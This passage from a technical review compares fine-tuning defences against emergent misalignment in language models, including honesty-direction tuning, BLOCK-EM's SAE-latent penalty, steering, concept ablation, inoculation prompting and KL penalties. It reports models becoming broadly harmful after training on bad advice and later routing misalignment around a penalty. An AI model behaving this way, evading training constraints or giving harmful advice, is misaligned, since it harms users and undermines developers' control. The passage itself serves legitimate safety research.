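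To tune the direction out, Ackerman penalised similarity to the honesty vector at layer 14. The penalty worked as intended at that layer, where the similarity fell to zero, and the pattern across the other layers looked the same as in the original model. But the behavioural results Ackerman discusses are for models tuned towards honesty or dishonesty, so they don't show whether the model with zero similarity became any less honest.

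There are reasons to doubt that it changed much. The original model's similarity to the vector was slight at most layers and tokens, so the penalty had little to remove. The unchanged pattern after layer 14 is also suspicious, since a component removed there should be missing from later layers too, unless they write it back. (If Ackerman measured each layer against its own vector, the later values could also stay the same because those vectors point elsewhere.)

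One anecdote does connect tuning the direction out with behaviour. A model tuned for dishonesty at some layers overplayed its role, adding giggles and winks to its answer about the wallet. Ackerman then tuned the direction out at later layers, which stopped the giggling, but the model still kept the wallet and planned to keep the money secret. Its answers to true-or-false questions also became confused. It answered "(C) Correct (B) False" to the claim that Lagos is the capital of Egypt.

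### Resistance to steering

In the same version, Ackerman tried to steer the trained models towards dishonesty. On the TruthfulQA questions, the honesty-tuned model resisted this steering significantly better than the original, but the truth-tuned model did not. This suggested that representation tuning might make a model more robust.

A reader of the forum post objected that the comparison favoured the honesty-tuned model, because its training had specifically made it less like the vector used for the attack. The reader suggested using automated attacks such as GCG, which searches for text that makes a model misbehave. The author replied that it was fair to compare token training and representation tuning directly, because the first was the existing approach and the second was the proposed alternative.

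The reply is reasonable if the question is which model is harder to steer along this vector. But the result may follow almost entirely from the tuned model's higher starting projection. Suppose the average projection onto the honesty vector is 1 in the original model and 5 in the honesty-tuned one. Steering that subtracts 3 leaves the original at −2 and the tuned model at 2, still on the honest side. This higher starting point would not hinder a jailbreak prompt that works through some other direction. The paper leaves robustness to malicious prompts for future work.

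### Moving towards one pole and away from the other

The paper's main results come from pulling hidden states towards a vector, which sounds like the reverse of a penalty. For a signed cosine, though, the two are the same. If c is the cosine with the honesty vector, the cosine with its opposite, the dishonesty vector, is −c, and

0.5 × (1 − c)/2 = 0.25 + 0.25 × (−c)

The constant term of 0.25 does not affect training, so honesty tuning is a signed cosine penalty on the dishonesty vector with a weight of 0.25.

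The paper gives some evidence that a representation penalty can change what a model does, including on prompts unlike its training data. But it tested only a penalty that pushes hidden states to the opposite end of the direction. A squared or clipped penalty stops at zero, and removing the dishonesty signal may not change the model's answers without a strong push towards honesty.

The models trained on cross-entropy alone give reason for caution about relying on the direction. In the paper, the truth-tuned model's hidden states were less similar to the honesty vector than the original model's, which Ackerman takes as a sign that it produced correct answers by a different mechanism. In the earlier version, the lie-tuned model was the best at giving wrong answers, yet it lacked the strong similarity to the dishonesty vector found in the dishonesty-tuned model. If a penalty on that vector had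 been active during lie tuning, it would have had little similarity to reduce. Ackerman did not test training on data that teach a bad behaviour while a penalty opposes it, but later work on misalignment features did.

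## Worked example: penalising misalignment features

Unlike Ackerman, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model on data that teach bad behaviour while penalising features that contribute to it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice and penalised the 20 SAE latents at layer 20 that had passed their steering tests. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty had prevented nearly all of the emergent misalignment. With further training, the misalignment gradually returned, even though the penalty term stayed close to zero.

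### The loss

At every answer token, the training program takes the layer-20 hidden state from the model in training and from a frozen copy of the original model, and runs both through the same autoencoder, which never changes. Write z for a latent's activation in the model in training and z₀ for its activation in the original. The latents form two groups. K⁺ holds those that rose when the researchers first made the model misaligned, and K⁻ holds those that fell. The penalty at one token is

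sum over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + sum over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)²

The program averages this over the answer tokens, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the cross-entropy loss.

The first sum penalises increases in K⁺ latents and the second penalises decreases in K⁻ latents, so the subtraction is reversed in the second. If a K⁺ latent rises from 0.20 to 0.24, it adds 0.0016 to the penalty, and if it drops to 0.10, it adds nothing. For a K⁻ latent, the same rise would add nothing and the drop would add 0.01. Because z₀ comes from the same token of the same text, the model can keep using a latent wherever the original model used it, for instance when explaining how a scam works.

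The penalty weights in these experiments look enormous because they multiply the squares of such small numbers. During selection, Ustaomeroglu and Qu treated a latent as especially promising if its average activation had shifted by at least 0.042. A rise of that size at every answer token would add about 0.0018 to the penalty. At λ = 1,000, that becomes about 1.8, which is comparable to the cross-entropy loss.

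SAE activations can't go below zero, so the penalty treats the two groups less evenly than the formula suggests. If a K⁻ latent is inactive in the original model at some token, it can't decrease, so the penalty has no effect on it there. If training pushes an active K⁻ latent to zero, the penalty on that latent reaches its maximum, but an encoder of the common ReLU type passes back no gradient for that token. The penalty can then raise the latent only through other tokens where the latent is still active.

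### A model that should still give bad advice

The datasets derive from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026). BLOCK-EM also adapts that paper's method of using steering to find features. Each dataset teaches a single kind of bad output. They cover finance, health, law, careers, education and cars, and one consists of code with security vulnerabilities.

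Ustaomeroglu and Qu count a run as successful only if the model learns to give bad financial advice and doesn't become harmful elsewhere. Bad financial advice isn't a desirable skill, but requiring the model to learn it makes the test much harder to pass by accident. A penalty that slowed all learning would reduce misalignment, but it would fail this test because the financial advice would stay good. The skill to be learned and the behaviour to be prevented are both kinds of misbehaviour here, whereas in most tests of this kind the skill, such as mathematics, has little to do with the behaviour. The penalty also acts only on financial answers, the one place where the model is supposed to misbehave.

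To measure misalignment, the researchers used 29 questions on subjects such as deception, power-seeking and illegal recommendations, none of which had been used to choose the latents. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the answers from 1 to 5 for severity, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The graders put refusals in a separate category, and the researchers counted incoherent, off-topic and absurd answers together as "incoherent". They used similar grading on answers to 30 to 100 held-out questions from the training domain to calculate the adherence score, the share of answers that were as bad as the training data was meant to make them.

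Selection and testing weren't fully separate, because the Qwen grader had also judged the steering tests used to pick the latents. There were only 29 questions, so a few unusual ones could shift the rates noticeably.

### One epoch of training

Training used rank-16 LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices for one epoch in batches of 64, which is only about 92 updates. Without a penalty, these updates raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40%.

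| λ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | near zero |
| 1,000 | 21% | negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

These are averages over three training runs and both graders. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so some of the improvement at the highest weight may come from answers becoming incoherent. This can't account for much of it, because even if every incoherent answer in the last row would otherwise have been misaligned, the rate would be only 14.8%. Refusals stayed rare at every weight, so the model wasn't avoiding harm by declining to answer.

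The model still learned its task. Adherence at λ = 1,000 was about the same as without a penalty and stayed high at much larger penalty weights, and the final cross-entropy loss rose only modestly. Evidently a model can learn to give bad financial advice without these latents moving much in the misaligned direction.

This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than most results for representation penalties, because the penalty was computed only from hidden states on financial answers, yet the model improved on questions about other things. The argument for the Safety-Direction Penalty was weakest on whether a restraint on the training texts carries over to different texts. Here it did, at least for 92 updates. The improvement was somewhat larger on the 44 prompts that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had used to choose the latents, as one would expect, but the trend was the same on both sets.

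In the sign-shuffling control mentioned earlier, the penalty worked much less well after Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly swapped latents between K⁺ and K⁻. This suggests that its benefit depended on giving latents the correct sign. If the penalty had worked by keeping these features small, or by restraining the model in some general way, the swap should have made little difference. Some benefit should still remain after the swap, because random reassignment leaves many latents with the correct sign.

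The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons between them. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially shift the rate measured with the standard test questions for emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took part of their test set from the same family of questions. The rates of 40% and 2.8% are therefore specific to these 29 prompts, but the large gap between them is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts because both were measured on the same questions.

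### Freezing the later layers

The penalty can't constrain layers 21 to 32, so they may learn to work around it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore repeated the sweep with those layers frozen, so that only layers 1 to 20 were trained on the task.

With λ at zero, freezing alone did almost nothing for safety, and 38% of answers were still misaligned. Adding the penalty cut misalignment to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its starting level even at λ = 50,000. Adherence and cross-entropy were no worse than when every layer could train. This seems clearly better than the original setup, where 12% of answers were incoherent when misalignment was pushed below 3%. The result suggests that much of that incoherence came from later layers adapting to states distorted by the penalty, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

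Freezing layers is also easy for a developer, because it reduces the number of weights to train. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have released their latent sets, so anyone fine-tuning this Llama model can skip the search for latents.

### Six domains, and the claim of no degradation

The 20 latents came from a model trained on bad financial advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused them unchanged while training on the other domains, and misalignment fell in each of those domains. On average across six domains, setting λ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.72 percentage points, and lowered adherence by 4.14%. The changes in misalignment and adherence are relative, so a 93% reduction would take a misalignment rate of 40% to 2.8%, and a 4.14% drop would take an adherence score of 90% to about 86%.

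Those losses are small compared with the large benefit, but they aren't zero. In the preprint's abstract, Ustaomeroglu and Qu nevertheless claim a reduction of up to 95% with "no degradation in model quality or target-task performance". In the abstract for ICML 2026, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, they raise the figure to 97% and drop the words about model quality, but keep the claim about task performance.

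The claim seems to rest on a different set of 42 latents, which they assembled by pooling candidates from several misaligned models. The paper gives its six-domain results in three places, and they don't agree:

| Place in the paper | Reduction in misalignment | Incoherence | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 97.71% | 1.43 points higher | +40.37% |
| Appendix text | 97% | 5.75% of answers | +40.37% |
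| Caption in the appendix | 95.10% | 0.88 points lower | +24.65% |

The first two rows could describe the same runs, but the third must come from different ones, because the appendix text and the caption both refer to λ = 10,000. The headline figures in the two abstracts match different rows.

A rise of 25% or 40% in adherence is also strange, because there is no obvious reason why suppressing misalignment features should make a model better at giving bad advice. A domain where the unpenalised model scored poorly may dominate the average, since a rise from 10% to 30% in one domain would count as +200%. Until this is explained, the result for the 20 latents, with its modest drawbacks, is safer to quote. Even that result is probably slightly too favourable, because the sweep over λ was scored on the same 29 questions used to calculate the headline figure.

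Ustaomeroglu and Qu replicated the basic finding in several settings. They repeated the entire procedure on health advice and got the same pattern, and the latents they found there also worked when they trained the model on finance. They then tried two other models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In both, latents found with financial advice reduced misalignment across six domains without raising incoherence, though adherence fell moderately. So the method isn't specific to one model, but all three models are small and the same team ran all the experiments.

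### Comparison with KL regularisation

An obvious alternative is to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities rather than in its hidden states. KL regularisation does this by adding a term to the loss for the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's. It needs no autoencoder, steering tests or misaligned model to learn from. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues studied such defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, intended for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API.

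Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the weight of the KL term from 0.01 to 1 in the same six domains. BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than the KL term for a similar loss of adherence. The KL term also tended to raise the cross-entropy loss more for the same gain in safety.

However, the test puts KL regularisation at a disadvantage. The KL term compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the training examples, where the original would give good advice. The penalty therefore grows as the model learns to give the bad advice it is being trained on. BLOCK-EM restrains only 20 features and does not penalise changes in the output probabilities, so it is much less likely to interfere with this learning. KL regularisation might do much better on a task that the original model already approached in roughly the right way.

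In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo (2026) used a KL term to train a model to learn a harmful task without the broader misalignment. The comparison in BLOCK-EM is therefore better read as a result about one KL penalty on one kind of task than about KL penalties in general.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained for more epochs, still penalising the same 20 latents. They held the learning rate constant at half its earlier starting value. In the earlier runs it had declined steadily to zero, so the weights should move roughly as much in the first epoch as they did in those runs.

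Misalignment gradually came back with more training, even with strong penalties. After two epochs (fewer than 200 updates) at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch without a penalty. The method can do better than this, since much larger weights had nearly eliminated misalignment after one epoch. But larger weights didn't stop the rise either.

The penalty stayed near zero for the whole run. It had also been small in the successful one-epoch runs, so a developer watching only the training curves would have had no warning of the change. The calculation with a weak, unpenalised route predicts this pattern, including that a larger λ fails to prevent it.

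Soligo's work suggests a reason why training keeps pushing in this direction. It found that general misalignment reaches a lower loss than narrow misalignment and withstands perturbations better. If the same is true here, a model that gives bad advice only about money can always lower its cross-entropy a little further by becoming harmful in general. A penalty on 20 latents adds to the loss when the model does this in the most convenient way, but becoming harmful in general would still lower the cross-entropy.

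The simplest response for a developer is to stop training early. The model had learned to give bad financial advice within one epoch, so there was little reason to train longer. But a harder task might need several epochs.

### Three explanations

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for the return of misalignment, which could all be partly true. The latents may have changed their meaning as the model changed, so that the penalty constrained features that no longer mattered. The layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't affect, may have learned to produce misaligned output without the penalised features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour the third explanation, that the 20 latents cover only some of the directions at layer 20 that can cause misalignment and the earlier layers learned to use others.

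They cite earlier findings that SAE features usually survive the step from a base model to a chat model as evidence against a change of meaning. They also checked that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the layer-20 hidden states accurately throughout the longer training. They acknowledge that this is only a sanity check. Good reconstruction means that the autoencoder's vectors still add up to the right hidden state, but it is weak evidence that each latent still has the same effect on the model's answers.

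The frozen-layer experiment is more informative. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the long training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, misalignment still returned, so it doesn't require the later layers to learn anything. The experiment supports a stronger argument than the paper makes. With those layers frozen, the model's output depends only on its layer-20 hidden states, which the original weights turn into words. Any misbehaviour must therefore come through those states, and the later layers must respond to a given set of states just as they did before fine-tuning. This rules out the version of the change-of-meaning explanation in which later layers start to use the old features differently.

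But this only settles the matter for the frozen run. When the later layers are free to train, they might still contribute.

### Activation patching

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching, which means replacing a running model's hidden states with those of another model. They inserted states from the original model into the model with 32% misaligned answers, whose layers had all been trainable.

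In their first experiment, they replaced the states of the prompt's tokens at a single layer, let the model write its answer without further changes, and repeated this for each layer. Replacing states before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. They call this weak evidence that the earlier layers are responsible, but it may be even weaker than they suggest, because earlier replacements affect more layers. Replacing the prompt's states at layer 5 changes the input that layers 6 to 32 get from the prompt, while replacing them at layer 28 affects only the last four layers. Earlier replacements would therefore probably have had more effect regardless of where the misalignment came from.

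The second experiment is much more convincing. As the model wrote its answer, the experiment replaced the layer-20 state of each new token with the state that the original model computed for the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to 0%. No answers were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept all their fine-tuned weights and could still attend to the prompt's states, which were not replaced. Apparently these layers can't produce the misbehaviour when the new tokens' layer-20 states come from the original model.

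This places the source of the misalignment at or before layer 20 but doesn't show which part of the hidden state causes it. Each patch replaces all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so it would remove misalignment that came from the original 20 latents, other SAE latents, or something the autoencoder doesn't represent.

### How strong the case for incomplete coverage is

The last of those possibilities is easy to overlook because the penalty stayed near zero on financial answers, whereas the graders found the misbehaviour on the 29 test questions. The original latents could have stayed inactive on the financial answers but become active on the test questions, and the penalty wouldn't have detected it. This would be a failure to generalise from the training text, and the remedy would be to penalise the same latents on a wider range of texts rather than add more latents. Measuring the original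 20 latents on the test questions, in the model where misalignment had returned, would test this directly.

Even if those 20 latents stay inactive everywhere, the model could still use much the same feature as before. The penalty acts on the encoder's output, while a latent's effect on the model depends on its decoder vector, and the encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Suppose the encoder computes the first coordinate minus the second, and the later layers respond only to the first. Adding (2, 2) to the hidden state moves it two units in the harmful direction but leaves the encoder's output, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. Ustaomeroglu and Qu allow for something like this when they mention directions that the chosen latents capture poorly.

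Their positive evidence for other latents comes from the repeated search described earlier. It found 20 latents at layer 20 that could still induce and repair misalignment, though with lower steering scores than the original set. The score gap may exaggerate how much weaker the new latents are, because half of the score measures how much steering reduces misalignment, and this model probably had less misalignment to reduce than the one used for the original search.

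Adding new latents to the penalty helped at every weight tested, but it also increased the set from 20 latents to 100. In the one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally prevented more misalignment, and it made little difference which misaligned model the latents came from. The improvement therefore shows that wider coverage helps, which fits the favoured explanation, but it doesn't show that the model had evaded the penalty through those particular latents. The right comparison would have been a set of 100 latents drawn only from the first search.

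The experiments are strong evidence that the misalignment passes through layer 20 and moderate evidence that it does so through features outside the original set. Extending the penalty to all of these features may not be practical. In the one-epoch tests on finance, penalising a sufficiently large set made the model worse at its task, and combining a large set with a large λ could destabilise training. Larger sets worked best with a smaller λ, so a developer who adds latents has to search for λ again.

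## Penalising, subtracting or projecting out the direction

Besides penalising a concept direction during fine-tuning, a developer can edit the hidden states by subtracting the direction, adding it or projecting it out. The developer usually removes the edit after training, but the weights may have adapted to it by then, so the finished model can behave quite differently from the model in training.

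### How each method changes the gradient

Let h be the hidden state at the edited layer, d the unit concept direction, and p the projection of h onto d. Let g(x) be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss when the later layers receive the state x.

| Method | State the later layers receive | Gradient that reaches h |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-projection penalty | h | g(h) + 2λp · d |
| Subtracting | h − αd | g(h − αd) |
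| Adding | h + αd | g(h + αd) |
| Projecting out | h − pd | g(h − pd), minus its component along d |

Adding or subtracting a constant vector changes the point at which the later layers' gradient is computed, but the gradient passes back through the edit unchanged. Projecting out d also changes that point, and it removes the gradient's component along d, because moving h along d no longer affects the later layers.

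In the earlier two-route example, the behaviour is z + 0.1u, where z is the position along the concept direction and u is a weaker route, and the training target is 4. If the developer subtracts 2 from z during training, the loss is lowest when z + 0.1u is 6 before the subtraction. When the developer stops subtracting after training, the model shows more of the behaviour than ordinary training would have produced, 6 instead of 4. If the developer adds 2 during training instead, the finished model ends up at 2.

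Adding 4 puts the loss at its minimum from the start, so neither z nor u moves. The advantage over a penalty is that this removes the pressure to learn the behaviour, so training does not reroute it through u. Projecting out holds z at 0 but keeps the pressure, so training slowly changes u until the behaviour returns to 4, as it does under a strong penalty. Experimental results match the example for subtracting and adding, but so far not for projecting out.

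### Subtracting the direction

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that subtracting a misalignment direction during training can make a model more misaligned. They trained all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on about 7,000 answers that gave harmful medical advice. Their direction was the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. During training, they subtracted four times this vector at three layers (38–40 in the 32B model, 20–22 in the 7B model). They then stopped subtracting it and collected 800 answers to eight general questions from each model.

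| Model | Misaligned, no steering | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| 32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in all three training runs for each model. A random direction of the same length never raised misalignment above the unsteered level, so general disruption can't explain the rise. Strength mattered at 7B, where half strength gave 37.8% in the one run that tested it. At 32B, half strength gave 33.5%, slightly more than the 31.3% at full strength with the same seed.

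Drake and Eberstadt explain the rise as compensation. The subtraction makes the training data harder to fit, so the optimiser pushes the hidden states further along the direction, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. The two-route example predicts the same effect.

They also suggest when removing the direction should help. Insecure code never states a harmful intent, and they think a LoRA adapter learns to write it partly by using the existing misaligned persona as a shortcut. Without the shortcut, the model learns the coding task another way. For openly harmful medical advice, they think the persona is part of a solution spread over many directions, and training restores whatever the edit removes. As evidence, they cut the medical model's weight change down to its largest components and found that misalignment came back gradually as they restored the rest.

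Removing the direction did reduce misalignment when the 32B model was trained on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. Over three runs, misalignment averaged 1.2%, compared with 5.1% without the edit and 5.0% with a random direction removed. However, the direction was projected out in these runs, not subtracted. The two experiments also differ in training data, layers and fine-tuning method, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

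The edit seems the most likely cause. In Nadaf's experiment, described below, misalignment disappeared when a persona subspace was projected out during LoRA training on openly bad financial advice. This suggests that openly harmful data isn't enough to make removal backfire. Subtracting the direction during LoRA training on code, and projecting it out during full fine-tuning on medical advice, would help distinguish between the explanations.

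Drake and Eberstadt also added the persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, to see whether this would cause misalignment. The misalignment rate was 0.50% with and without it. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction in training isn't enough to make it broadly misaligned. But adding an unwanted direction during training is a known way to prevent a model from learning it, so an increase was unlikely.

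None of these experiments tests a loss penalty. A penalty acts on the unedited hidden state, so a model that compensated by raising its projection would increase its loss, and there is no edit to remove after training. In the two-route example, a penalty on z can delay the behaviour but never produces more of it than ordinary training would. The steering result is therefore poor evidence that penalties increase the behaviour they target. It does show that pressure against a direction may fail to reduce a behaviour while the model still needs that behaviour to fit the training data.

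A penalty on a trait's direction can fail because the model learns to represent the trait along other directions. According to Nadaf, this happened when Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, added such a penalty to the loss.

### Projecting the direction out

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They find directions linked to an unwanted behaviour, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and project them out on every forward pass of training. They then test the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that, with directions from principal components, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. The directions come from comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned, so the developer must first produce a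 misaligned model.

The LoRA experiment on insecure code used the same method with a single difference-in-means direction. The model still learned much of the narrow task. In one run, 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when the researchers projected out a random direction.

Nadaf instead took the persona subspace from the original model, before any harmful training, and projected out up to four directions at each of three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during LoRA training on bad financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, across 2,100 answers from three runs. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

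The result held in several other tests. After a second epoch, 0.024% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the projection. When the training data was advice on extreme sports, the projection reduced the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. The rate also stayed at 0.0% in financial training when Nadaf first removed the part of the subspace that overlapped with the model's ordinary assistant character.

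The random control is weaker than it looks because four random directions out of 5,120 would hold less than 0.1% of a typical hidden state's squared length, and the persona subspace holds considerably more. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

The larger problem is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. It gave bad advice on 90.2% of financial test questions without the projection and on 0.0% with it. Nadaf had set the maximum acceptable loss at five percentage points. The result also fails the standard that Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied to BLOCK-EM, which required the model to learn the bad advice without becoming harmful elsewhere.

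It is hard to tell whether the projection removed a tendency to misbehave or stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. Nadaf scored narrow and broad misbehaviour on the same alignment scale, so anything that made all the answers more benign would lower both. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still write as a bad character on request.

The model did not give bad financial advice, which may also explain why misalignment did not return in the second epoch, whereas it did in BLOCK-EM. If the model had not learned another way to give such advice, it had probably not learned another way to be broadly harmful either.

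### Separating the forward pass from the gradient

Projecting out a direction changes both the states that later layers receive and the gradient passed back to earlier layers. In two experiments that changed only the gradient, removing its component along the unwanted directions did almost nothing to prevent misbehaviour.

In the first, Nadaf trained a LoRA adapter on only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and removed the persona component from each of the adapter's weight updates. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it, and the model learned the narrow task equally well. The filter probably made little difference because it restricts only what the adapter writes, and the original weights can still write along the persona directions when their inputs change. A penalty on hidden states would apply to movement along those directions, whichever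 weights caused it.

The opposite filter, which kept only the persona component of each update, lowered misalignment to 11.5% and the rate of bad financial advice to 50.7%. So the persona component has some effect, but most of the misalignment seems to come from other changes to the weights.

Nadaf also tried blocking updates along a different set of eight directions, taken from the weight changes of three models that were already misaligned. This reduced misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also greatly weakened the model's preference for answers in the voice of a capable bad author when it was asked to portray one.

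In the second experiment, reported in *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on answers written to be evil. They left the forward pass unchanged and altered the gradient's component along an "evil" direction at every layer and token. A judge model scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

| Change to the gradient along the evil direction | Evil score |
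|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Component removed | 89.6 |
| Component always pushes away from evil | 0.5 |
| Component always pushes towards evil | 96.1 |

The same changes along a random direction had no real effect. With ordinary training data, a constant push towards evil was enough to produce a score of 97.7.

The two experiments suggest that projecting out works mainly by changing the forward pass. They aren't an exact test, because one filtered weight updates and the other used a single direction, whereas Nadaf's successful projection used several. Blocking the gradient along d may still be necessary. If that gradient could pass through the projection, training would keep raising p without lowering the loss, and the finished model would have the excess p.

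The third row of the table is the closest of these results to a loss penalty. Like a signed projection penalty, the method adds a constant push away from the direction, and this almost completely stopped the model from learning the trait. But when Grant and colleagues kept forcing the gradient either way beyond one epoch, the hidden states moved far along the direction and the model's answers became incoherent. A signed projection penalty has the same weakness. A penalty with a minimum should avoid it, though they did not test one.

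### Adding the direction, or a prompt

Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, so the model has less to learn from data that express the trait. The direction is usually a persona vector, the difference in means between answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite. Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The training prompts include an instruction to misbehave, which the developer leaves out after training.

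Grant and colleagues compared steering with inoculation over three epochs of LoRA training. They steered by adding twice the evil vector at layer 20, and inoculated by giving each example one of three prompts that encouraged evil answers. On their more extreme training data, the evil score was 91.7 without a defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. On milder data, the scores were 34.3, 1.3 and 2.0 respectively.

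They chose these strengths with a test that other developers could copy. They rewrote the evil training answers in capital letters, a harmless trait that a selective defence should still let the model learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals. Even at these moderate strengths, steering cut that to 50.8% and inoculation to 54.8%. Stronger steering lowered the evil score to 2.8, but at high strength both methods also blocked the capitals.

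Before training, Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden state. It was 0.012 without a defence, −0.021 with steering and 0.002 with inoculation, so steering reversed the push towards evil and inoculation nearly cancelled it.

After training, they removed the added vector and measured the hidden states again. Along the evil vector, the steered model's states were 7.0 units lower than the original model's, while the undefended model's were 5.7 units higher and the inoculated model's were 2.2 units higher. This is good evidence that weights adapt to an edit, here in the opposite direction to the compensation that Drake and Eberstadt propose for subtraction.

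Steering can also reduce a trait that the model already has, because it pushes the other way. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already evil and trained it further on the same data. Its score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without a defence, and 0.7 points lower with inoculation. Inoculation was more effective with one fixed prompt instead of three, but it still removed much less of an existing trait than steering did.

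In the two-route example, the model learns nothing when the added amount minimises the loss. In real training, the loss on the evil data was lowest when Grant and colleagues added 0.75 times the vector, but a model trained with the full vector still scored 63.3. The vector presumably supplies only part of what makes the training answers evil, and the model learns the rest. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss further than steering did at any strength.

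The gradient also does not reliably predict how well steering will work. In the same model, steering reversed the push towards hallucination, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering reversed the gradient along the evil vector more strongly than inoculation did, but the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation.

Drake and Eberstadt had more success with inoculation than with projecting out the direction in their LoRA runs on insecure code. They presented the code as a legitimate security exercise, and none of 2,400 answers from three runs was misaligned. But the share of the model's code that was insecure fell from about 27% to 10%, so inoculation also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour.

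### Penalties without a chosen direction

Kaczér and colleagues tested two penalties that restrain change in general. The first is a KL penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities. Unlike a penalty at a single layer, it reaches every trainable layer. The second, LDIFS, works on hidden states:

LDIFS penalty = ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x is the concatenation of the hidden states from every fifth layer at all tokens, and x₀ is the corresponding vector for the original model. The penalty is anchored to the original model and covers every direction at those layers.

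They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with one training run for each result. The last row shows a method that adds 5% harmless examples to the training data, choosing those that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the training domain | Incoherent on general questions |
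|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

LDIFS changed almost nothing, including how much of the narrow behaviour the model learned. Varying the penalty weight from 0.01 to 1 also made very little difference. Even the largest weight was probably too small to restrain training, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger penalty on hidden states would work.

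The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also blocked nearly half of the narrow behaviour. Its effect on harmless tasks varied. Kaczér and colleagues created an algebra task in which symbols such as + and − swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three altered versions, compared with 0–1% with the KL penalty. But the penalty improved accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 44.6%. It seems most harmful when the correct answers contradict the original model's answers. BLOCK-EM's comparison with KL, which also favoured BLOCK-EM, used training data of this kind.

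The effect of preventative steering varied widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. Steering barely changed how often the model wrote insecure code (51.6% without steering, 51.3% with it), but it reduced bad medical advice from 51.7% to 29.7%. In the 32B model, bad medical advice fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

Projecting out the direction shows a similar pattern. Insecure code largely remained in one experiment, while bad financial advice disappeared in the other. Giving reckless advice is probably closer to the misaligned persona than writing faulty code, so an edit aimed at the persona is more likely to remove it. This makes it more impressive that BLOCK-EM's penalty, at least for one epoch, let a model learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

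Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. Training on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy instead fell to 38% when the evil vector was added at the strength used in the table above, and stayed at 66% at a fifth of that strength. A model steered towards evil probably writes too few correct answers to learn from. The KL penalty at its lowest weight lowered the trained model's accuracy by only three points, and inoculation did not lower it.

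### When each choice is supported

Among the methods that use a direction, preventative steering has the broadest support for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Two groups found that it works in several models, though it did little against hallucination. It suits a developer who suspects that the training data contain an unwanted trait and doesn't want the model to learn any of it. Developers should choose the steering strength by testing on a harmless skill, like the one with capital letters. The results so far are a reason to avoid the method in reinforcement learning.

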